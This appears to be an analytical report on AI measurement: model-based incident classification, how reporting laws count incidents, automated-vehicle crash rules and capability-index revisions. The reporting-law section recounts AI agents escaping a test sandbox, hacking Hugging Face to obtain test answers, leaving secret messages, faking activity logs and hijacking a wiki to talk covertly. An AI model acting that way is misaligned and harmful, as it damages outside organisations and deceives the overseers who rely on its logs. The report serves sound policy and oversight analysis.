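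The June update announced a plan to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised prompts, which may explain the difference between the two versions. MIT's notes beside the charts don't include the model, the prompt or the date of the last full run. A reader who compared the versions could easily conclude that AI incidents had become less likely to involve high-risk systems. Models also did worst on risk level in the pilot, so a new prompt would be expected to affect that classification most.

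AIID's site has another version of the labels, which puts 193 of 988 incidents (20%) in the fraud subdomain, against 329 of about 1,217 (27%) in the earlier tracker. Newer incidents probably explain most of the gap, but a researcher who takes the labels from AIID will get a different fraud share from one who uses MIT's charts.

The reported rise in fraud seems fairly reliable. The category is large, both versions of the tracker show the increase, and AIID's editors also describe deepfake scams as prominent. However, a roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026) attributes that prominence partly to what the press reports. AIID's breakdown by type of harm also uses overlapping categories, so its counts can't be converted into shares that add up to 100%.

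### The case for machine classification

Mylius gives two reasons for using a language model. It can keep up if the number of reports grows quickly, and it can apply a new taxonomy to every past incident. The second reason matters more for trends. Human coders tire, leave and change their minds, but a single model with a fixed prompt can classify all of AIID's history under one rule. It could also classify the entire database under both an old and a new prompt, giving a comparability ratio for every category in every year. Health statisticians needed a large project to calculate these ratios for one year of death certificates.

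A model's labels also have to be consistent across repeat runs. In MIT's pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same label 94% of the time on average, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 only 69%. After the team revised the prompt for the EU risk levels, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two human reviewers on all five classifications.

This is weak evidence so far, for three reasons. With ten incidents, one changed label moves the agreement on a category by ten percentage points. The team chose the winning prompt using the same ten incidents on which it reported the result. And the comparison favours the models, because the team scored them against a consensus reached by the two reviewers, but scored the reviewers against each other. If the reviewers agree on 70% of labels and each wins half of their disagreements, each matches the consensus 85% of the time. A model that matches it 75%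 of the time would beat the 70% human baseline and still be worse than either reviewer. A fairer test would use a third reviewer who had no part in the consensus.

The human baseline for severity was also only 0.31, which is easy to beat. Mylius had earlier estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. Researchers already use these ratings as data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 44,940 of them, covering 1,498 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns on the tracker's home page, *How is AI harming us?*, that nobody has completed a systematic validation study and that users should treat trends as indicative.

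Reclassifying every incident with the same prompt could still produce different error rates for different years. Old incidents may have years of follow-up articles and court documents, while new ones may have a single news story. A recent model may also use facts about a famous case that were in its training data but aren't in the reports. MIT told its human reviewers not to use outside knowledge, but it is hard to check whether a model follows the same instruction. A validation sample should therefore include incidents from both 2019 and 2025.

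To estimate a false-inclusion rate of 5% to within two points, with 95% confidence, reviewers would need to check only about 460 incidents that don't belong to the category. At 15 minutes each, this would take one reviewer around 115 hours. A random sample of that size would contain about nine cases from a category that makes up 2% of incidents, so reviewers would need to add extra records from the rare categories. MIT plans a larger study and will hold back some human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker after each update.

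## How reporting laws decide which incidents enter official counts

Public incident databases draw mostly on press reports, while official counts under the new AI laws start with a developer deciding whether an event inside its own company meets a legal definition. In July 2026, a single event that tested several of these definitions led to a report in the EU but not in California.

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability, with some safety filters switched off, in an environment meant to have no internet access. Agents built on two models, one of them unreleased, escaped and broke into Hugging Face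 to find the test answers, though nobody had told them to. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

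### What the laws require

SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both start in 2027, use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", and a voluntary Code of Practice adds more specific duties for its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act | EU, Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act |
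|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | Death, injury or catastrophic damage in three clauses; none in the fourth | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights duties | Similar harms, plus cybersecurity breaches | Same as California |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Same, if the provider has signed | More than 10^26 operations |
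| Who reports | The developer; the public may also report | The provider | The signatory | The developer |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 72 hours |
| Totals published | Yearly and anonymised, from 2027 | No duty in Article 55, which sets the reporting rule | No duty | Yearly reports from a new state office, which may or may not include incident totals |

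The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves many of the words in its definition undefined or vague. The Code is more exact about deadlines for follow-up reports. After the first report, a company sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

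Reporting deadlines affect trends less than definitions do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with the tiered deadlines in other rules. A developer that discovered an incident on 20 December could report it to New York that year and to California the next, but such differences move only a few cases between years.

A California report can be very short. The law, as AGORA reproduces it, requires a report to include the date, a brief description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see only the yearly summary.

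### Which clause kept the event out in California

SB 53 has four clauses, and an incident needs to meet only one of them:

| Type of incident | What the clause also requires | Hugging Face event |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (its learned parameters) | Death or bodily injury | Doesn't qualify |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Doesn't qualify |
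| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Doesn't qualify, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The behaviour happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

KQED offered another explanation, writing that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion, which appears only in the deception clause and covers only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena write that, to their knowledge, it was not meant to involve an attack on a real company. The exclusion better fits another case in KQED's article, in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed-off system in April because a researcher had asked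 it to try.

The compute cutoff may also have excluded the event. At the August hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If both OpenAI models had used less than 10^26 operations, the law would not have applied to them. But a lower cutoff alone would not have made the event reportable, because the event would still have had to meet one of the four clauses.

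If the loss-of-control clause did not require death or injury, the event would probably have qualified. It might also have qualified under the deception clause if that clause did not mention catastrophic risk. These harm requirements therefore explain the outcome better than the compute cutoff or the exclusion for evaluations does.

Whether the deception clause applies is less clear than Snow's answer suggests. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local dates the report to late August, after the hearing. The findings make deception much easier to argue, which leaves the question of catastrophic risk.

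SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach involved both. Arnold and Llerena still think catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused no injuries and little financial loss, which is far from mass harm. They also object that a developer has to know how dangerous an incident was before having to report it, although the report is supposed to help the government find that out.

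### Why a similar event might not count in the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, but it is less clear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably wouldn't cover the event, which killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously harm property. The European Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that the event was reportable but that future ones may not be.

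Both positions could be right if the duty to report came mainly from the Code. OpenAI had signed it, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. A company that hadn't signed might not have had to report the same accident. The EU's count would then depend partly on which companies had signed, and it could fall if one withdrew.

Another gap concerns unreleased models. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption excludes real-world testing, but that it is unclear whether it covers a model that escapes from a contained test. This could matter a lot, because OpenAI said it never released the model chiefly responsible for the breach. But the Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties to assess and reduce risk apply from the start of a model's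 large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing.

If the narrow reading is adopted, the EU's count could fall while accidents become more common. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards, and think the gap between internal and public models may grow. An increasing share of accidents would then involve internal models and go uncounted.

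Misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm is also hard to classify. OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Nothing was stolen. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (2026) notes that no deadline obviously applies to such a case. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but the Commission wouldn't say when. Outside researchers had discovered the wiki, so OpenAI's own monitoring would not have led to a report.

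In another case, the Commission did expect a report but didn't get one. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the RubyGems, wiki and Hugging Face events were the only ones that qualified that year, the share reported would be two-thirds, and that includes a wiki report whose date is unknown.

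Enforcement may raise the share of incidents that are reported. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has also tried to make reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. In November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

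### Who wants to change the definitions

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. An expert told him that this could also hinder competitors. The concern is reasonable, since OpenAI says that its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

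Anthropic's main threshold proposal, a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, would cover more models but would not by itself have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. Anthropic does disclose incidents that no clause clearly covers. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the company itself told the government when one of its models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website instead of a practice copy.

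State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that the work wasn't finished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing in his veto message that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

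GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, a pilot of legal protection for companies that report early, and rules about which data developers must keep. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues ask California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, which it can't do if no incidents are reportable.

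Arnold and Llerena would define reportable incidents by what the government could learn from them. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in areas such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures could all qualify. They think a wide definition is acceptable because the reporting duty is light, and would keep the narrow categories for laws that demand more.

There are also arguments for a narrow definition. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state did not design SB 53 to capture every cyber incident at an AI company. The legislature wrote in the law's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A narrow definition is also easier to apply consistently, because two officials are more likely to agree on whether somebody died than on whether a model was deceptive. But a count based on death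 and mass damage may stay at zero for years, and would then show no trend until such harm occurred.

### What an amendment would do to a yearly count

By the end of November 2026, at least nine episodes had become public in which models escaped a test or acted on outside systems without permission. Five involved OpenAI: Hugging Face, the German wiki, RubyGems, a post on the code-sharing site GitHub and a breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Two involved Anthropic, one Google and one Meta. Applying different rules to the same nine episodes gives very different totals:

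| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| SB 53 as written | 0 clear cases, plus the disputed Hugging Face breach |
| SB 53 without the injury requirement for loss of control | Up to 9 |
| GovAI's wider scope | 9, plus near misses that nobody has disclosed |
| The same, with a record for each outside organisation in Google's case | At least 11 |

The second row has a range because SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. In Google's case, according to Soares, the model guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test. Lawyers might disagree about whether that was a loss of control or a badly configured test. The last row is higher because the model reached three companies. METR's investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, but any sensible rule would count that as one incident.

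If California adopted the wider scope in 2027 and the same nine episodes occurred the next year, its count would go from about zero to nine even though models escaped no more often. The rise would probably be larger, since companies would also have to report cases they now keep to themselves. A comparability ratio can't link the two series because the old count is zero.

Recalculating the counts for earlier years would also be hard. Developers don't have to send California the cases that fall short of the definition, so the state has no records of them to review. GovAI's recommendation on data preservation would help if developers had to keep records of incidents whether or not they were reportable at the time.

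The state could partly solve this if it published its total by clause, since developers already have to state on the reporting form why an incident qualifies. After an amendment, incidents that met one of the original clauses would continue the old series and the rest would start a new one. The law limits the yearly summary to anonymised and aggregated information, but a breakdown into a few categories seems compatible with that unless the numbers are so small that they identify a company.

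Other proposals would change the share of incidents reported without changing the definition. Legal protection, for example, should encourage companies to report. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that safety-critical industries rarely use one reporting system for both learning and punishment, because the prospect of fines discourages voluntary reports. They also cite an estimate that the US aviation agency's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI incidents yet, because it requires several independent sources to check against each other.

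Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to adjust the scope of reporting over time, and note that some kinds of event may become less important to report once people understand them well. Dropping these events makes sense for a regulator with limited staff, but they would disappear from yearly counts just as they became common. A regulator that used this power would need a public change log, and ideally a simple tally of the types it had dropped.

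Even without an amendment, California's total will be hard to interpret. The state's yearly review of SB 53's definitions does not cover the incident definition. The yearly summary covers incidents that officials reviewed since the previous one, so a backlog would move cases into a later year's total. The law also encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models and lets members of the public file reports. Either kind of report could become more common after a highly publicised accident.

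New federal rules could lower the count. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of state reporting, and that rule need not require any reports to go to California. Hoefer writes that the White House's AI task force has asked a senior defence official to design a process for labs to report incidents to the federal government. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would displace incident reporting under the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on LessWrong. If the state laws stay in force, one accident could appear in three state totals and the EU's files, so adding the totals would count it several times.

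### Crash reports for automated vehicles

US road safety has a longer official series with the same kind of problem. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises, and driverless systems such as those in robotaxis.

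NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and included 392 driver-assistance crashes and 130 driverless ones. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. NHTSA cautioned against using such figures to compare companies, partly because some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars automatically, while others may hear of a crash only if a customer complains.

NHTSA's third amendment to the order took effect on 16 June 2025. The Department of Transportation presented it as a way to cut unnecessary reporting while keeping the information that matters for safety. The main changes affected the two kinds of system differently:

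| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance crash | Reportable after a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, or a tow | A tow alone no longer makes a crash reportable |
| Serious driverless crash | Reportable on the same grounds, including a tow | A tow still makes a crash reportable |
| Minor driverless crash | Reportable monthly, however small the damage | Reportable only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 |
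| Deadline for serious crashes | One day | Five days |

Both counts should therefore drop in June 2025 for reasons unrelated to safety. In an invented example, companies report 100 driver-assistance crashes in the last month under the old rule, 25 of which qualify only because a vehicle was towed. The next month, they report 80 under the new rule. The published count falls by 20%, but the number of crashes that meet the new rule rises from 75 to 80, or about 7%.

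For driverless systems, an amendment like this can hide growth. Suppose companies report 100 driverless crashes in the last month under the old rule, 20 of them with damage below $1,000, and 130 in the first month under the new rule, which excludes those smaller crashes. The published count rises 30%, but the count under the new definition rises from 80 to 130, or about 63%. Much of that increase could come from robotaxi companies adding cars and cities.

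Analysts can correct the driver-assistance series fairly well because NHTSA publishes a record of each crash, with fields for injuries, airbags and towing. They can remove the old cases that qualified only because of a tow and recount every year since 2021. The driverless series is harder to correct because the older records show whether there was property damage but not how much it cost. Analysts could count only driverless crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, which the amendment hardly affects, but the sample would be smaller.

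They should also count crashes instead of reports. A manufacturer and an operator may both report the same crash, and a company may file updates to its first report. The longer deadline probably reduces updates, because companies have more time to gather the facts before they file.

NHTSA's files don't include the miles each system drove, so even a corrected series can't show whether driving became safer. A driverless fleet that doubled its mileage and cut its crash rate by a quarter would still have 50% more crashes.

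## How revisions to capability indices and categories change measured progress

People can count crashes and training runs, but capability has no natural unit, so anyone who builds a capability index has to choose one. A revision can change the unit as well as the data, so two versions of an index can give different growth rates for the same models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index turns scores into points

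The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows its method, item response theory, from educational testing. The theory compares students who took different exams by estimating the difficulty of each exam and the ability of each student at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for how well a model should do on a benchmark:

*Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

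Capability is the model's ECI, while difficulty and slope belong to the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise from there. Epoch's example compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Solving the equation for capability gives the number of points between two scores:

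*Capability − difficulty = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope*

The log-odds are −1.39 for a score of 20% and 1.39 for 80%, so a model must gain 2.77 ÷ slope index points to get from one to the other. That is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, roughly the recent pace of the best models, this takes two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI. Progress therefore looks much faster on ARC-AGI, even though the index rises at the same rate.

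Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. Because the equation depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, Epoch needs two anchors to fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### Which revisions can change a trend

Moving those two anchors would change the growth rates but not the ratios between them. If Epoch AI set the anchors at 100 and 200 instead, each old point would become five new ones and each benchmark's slope would shrink to a fifth, so every expected score would stay the same. Growth of 8 points a year would become 40, and 15 would become 75, but the second rate would still be almost twice the first. Epoch AI says that only changes in the index's growth rate are meaningful, not the absolute rates.

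New test results can also change how much capability a point represents, even if the anchor models and their scores stay the same. Suppose they put GPT-5 10% further above Claude 3.5 Sonnet than before. Epoch still scores the two models 150 and 130, so each point now represents 10% more capability, and the measured gap between any two other models shrinks by about 9%. Growth of 15 points a year in one version of the index and 14 in the next could therefore reflect the same underlying rate.

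Revisions that change the gaps between models unevenly distort measured trends more than uniform revisions do, and comparing rankings won't reveal them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a capability index to estimate that the price of AI services at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then dropped the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the answers during training. The ranking of models hardly changed (0.998, where 1 is a perfect match), but the price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, a shift two-thirds as large as the original trend.

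At least three kinds of revision can change the gaps in this way. One is a change in which benchmarks the index includes. Epoch AI launched the index with nearly 40 and it now has 41, but similar totals can include different benchmarks.

Epoch also has a new inclusion rule, which requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, whereas its FAQ describes a minimum of four results of any kind. Under the new rule, a very strong model that scores above 90% on most of its tests stays off the chart until somebody runs it on harder ones, which could delay a new record.

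Epoch takes a model's best result on each benchmark, and many recent models have several levels of thinking effort. Suppose a model has five equally good settings and its scores vary randomly by about 3 percentage points. Its best score will then be about 3.5 percentage points above its average, which is worth 1.7 ECI points near the middle of the WeirdML curve. If models had one setting in 2023 and five in 2026, taking the best score would add about 0.6 ECI points a year to the trend.

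### What changed in 2026

Epoch has published the data behind two analyses of the index, one with models up to December 2025 (Epoch AI) and one with data from 1 September 2026 (Epoch AI). Many models appear in both, so the tables show how much scores moved while the models stayed the same:

| Model | Earlier data | September 2026 data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
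| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.7 | 62.9 | +11.1 |

Part of the change comes from the earlier analysis including models from before 2023, although Epoch found that this barely affected the rankings. Weak models moved most, which matters little for a trend in the best score. Changes near the top were small, but they put GPT-5.2 slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which had led it in the earlier data. The record for the end of 2025 rose from 154.0 to 155.1 because the later data include GPT-5.2 Pro. Despite these changes, the index rose 10.5 points a year from GPT-4 to the last record of 2025 in both versions.

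In November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch had previously measured uncertainty by refitting the index to resampled data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identified a weak point in the new method within weeks. Epoch assumes that scores follow a beta distribution around their expected value. That distribution can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. The choice of 99.9% affects how strongly a perfect score counts as evidence.

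On a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1, about what Epoch assumes for a typical benchmark before seeing the data, a perfect score recorded as 99.9% is about nine times as likely from a model that should average 99% as from one that should average 95%. If perfect scores are recorded as 99%, the two models are equally likely to get one. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, those models are eight ECI points apart. A model's other results limit the effect of this recording choice, but the choice mainly affects strong models, so it could change the slope of the recent trend.

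This makes the latest record harder to interpret. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Epoch's September trend gave about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. If the 174 comes from the Bayesian version, the score and the trend were calculated with different methods, and some of the six extra points could be due to that difference. Fitting the September data with both methods would show how many.

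### One index or several

A single index is based on the assumption that a more capable model should do better on every benchmark. If one model is better at mathematics and another at programming, that difference can only enter the equation as noise.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a partial solution. Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability using only benchmarks from one field. In Epoch's example, a model with a general score of 155 gets 160 for mathematics, a difference equal to about four months of progress at the recent pace. *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* (2026), a post by the statistician who now manages the index, says that Claude models systematically do better at software engineering than other models with similar general scores. The title of the Epoch analysis it links to adds that they underperform at mathematics.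 Adding programming benchmarks would therefore raise Claude models relative to the others.

Researchers outside Epoch have rebuilt the index with four separate abilities: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks) and legacy question answering. They also added human test-takers, whose scores show why one scale isn't enough. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI and score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The best models are ahead of every human group on the science scale, including committees of experts, but behind the experts on the puzzle scale.

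Four scales predicted held-out scores better than one, but they need far more data than exists. Only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, so the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of their ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved some forecast dates by months or years. Epoch's single index is more stable partly because it doesn't address these questions.

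### Did progress speed up in April 2024?

Epoch's best-known finding from the index is that progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024. Epoch fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines rise 8.3 points per year until 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points per year afterward, a ratio of 1.85. When Epoch resampled the data, 90% of the ratios fell between 1.3 and 3.1, and the break ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines scored better than one on the Bayesian information criterion in about 80% of the samples.

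Epoch later corrected how it joined the two lines, which moved the break by one day. The September 2026 analysis was a much bigger test because it used newer scores, dropped all pre-2023 models and replaced the break with a split by model type. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained about 14 points a year after September 2024. Other models gained about 6 a year, for a ratio of roughly 2.2.

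The acceleration therefore holds under this revision, though its size depends on the rate before it. Here are several versions of both rates, where the rows that run from one model to another use only those two scores:

| Models and period | Points a year |
|---|---|
| **Before the break** | |
| Epoch's fitted line, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (January 2022) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14.1 |
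| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.4 |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 |
| **After the break** | |
| Epoch's fitted line, April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14.2 |

The later growth rate hardly changes, but the earlier one varies widely depending on whether the period starts before or after GPT-4, which was a large jump followed by a slow year. Growth up to GPT-4 was about as fast as growth since 2024 when measured from Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, but half as fast when measured from GPT-3.5, which came less than seven weeks later. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the interval for Megatron-Turing's score runs from 94 to 127.

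Some of the apparent change in slope was a jump in level. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, their trend line started 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of growth at the slower rate. A fit that requires the two lines to meet can't show a jump, so it shows a steeper slope instead. Epoch's first analysis also didn't test a smooth exponential curve, which would have no break.

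The mix of benchmarks is a more serious problem. In the four-ability version, the tests that best define legacy question answering had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier. The index therefore measures older models largely with one kind of test and newer models with another, and the switch came at about the same time as the break. Suppose models had always gained 8 points a year at answering questions and 16 a year at long tasks. An index that moved from one to the other in 2024 could show progress doubling though neither rate had changed. Results from models tested on both kinds limit this error only if the two abilities rise together.

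METR, a nonprofit evaluator, uses a separate set of tasks to measure how long a task AI can complete, and Epoch found that growth in this measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. That is a much smaller speed-up than the 90% estimate, but it came at about the same time. In a post, the index's manager calls the evidence for an acceleration with reasoning models "pretty conclusive", and that seems right about the direction of the change. The two measures could still share a bias, since both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can train their models on such tasks. The estimate of a 90% speed-up in April 2024 is best treated as one among several.

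### METR's time horizon

METR gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long each one would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time:

*Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (log of horizon − log of human time)))*

This is the same equation as Epoch's, with human time in place of difficulty. Using time gives the measure a unit that people understand, and a doubling means the same thing in 2023 as in 2026. In the version of METR's data that Epoch used, the horizon was 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a doubling every 171 days over 32 months.

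In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, increased the number that take a person more than eight hours from 14 to 31, and changed the software that runs the tests. Its estimate of how quickly the length of tasks models can complete has doubled since 2023 fell from about 165 days to about 131, which raises annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The old set had so few long tasks that it could hardly measure the strongest models. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 20 hours, a factor of 11, compared with a factor of about four for GPT-4.

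By February the new task set was also nearly saturated, according to METR, which put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. When a model succeeds at almost every task, the data show that its horizon is long but not how long, so the estimate depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve. The manager of Epoch's index, who had worked with METR on this problem, writes that modelling assumptions increasingly affect the results.

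Errors in the times people take to complete tasks affect models' time horizons far more than the horizons' growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in those times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the difference between one person and another changed them by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, much as a uniform error in compute estimates does not change their growth rate.

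ErnestScribbler couldn't check for an error that grows with the length of the task. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. If each doubling in recorded time were really a 2.2-fold increase, a doubling time of 131 days would become 115 days.

### An index with version numbers

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, averages the results of ten benchmarks. Version 4.0, from January 2026, replaced three benchmarks that tested competition mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The best models had come close to full marks on some of these. The top score fell from 73 to 50, although no model had got worse.

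Suppose an index averages ten equally weighted benchmarks, and a model scores 95% on the three being replaced and 20% on their replacements. Its index score falls by 22.5 points. The revision also leaves more room for growth, because the three old benchmarks could add at most 1.5 more points, while a rise from 20% to 60% on the new ones would add 12. The company can score current models under both versions, but scaling older scores by 50 ÷ 73 would assume, like any simple splice, that every model lost the same proportion. A weak model that scored 20% on both sets would lose nothing.

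A reader who sees a score of 73 labelled version 3 and a score of 50 labelled version 4 is unlikely to compare them. Epoch's index has no such warning, because Epoch keeps the anchors at 130 and 150 through every revision. This is convenient for readers but makes scores from different versions look more comparable than they are.

### When a company decides that it has reached a threshold

AI companies also publish capability categories that trigger safety measures when a model or the company reaches them. Someone could use the number reached each year as a measure of progress or danger. Anthropic's filings in autumn 2026 show how much that number can depend on wording.

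On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in an amendment to its prospectus, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had said that Anthropic didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because Anthropic based its statement to investors on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, while the system card describes one model.

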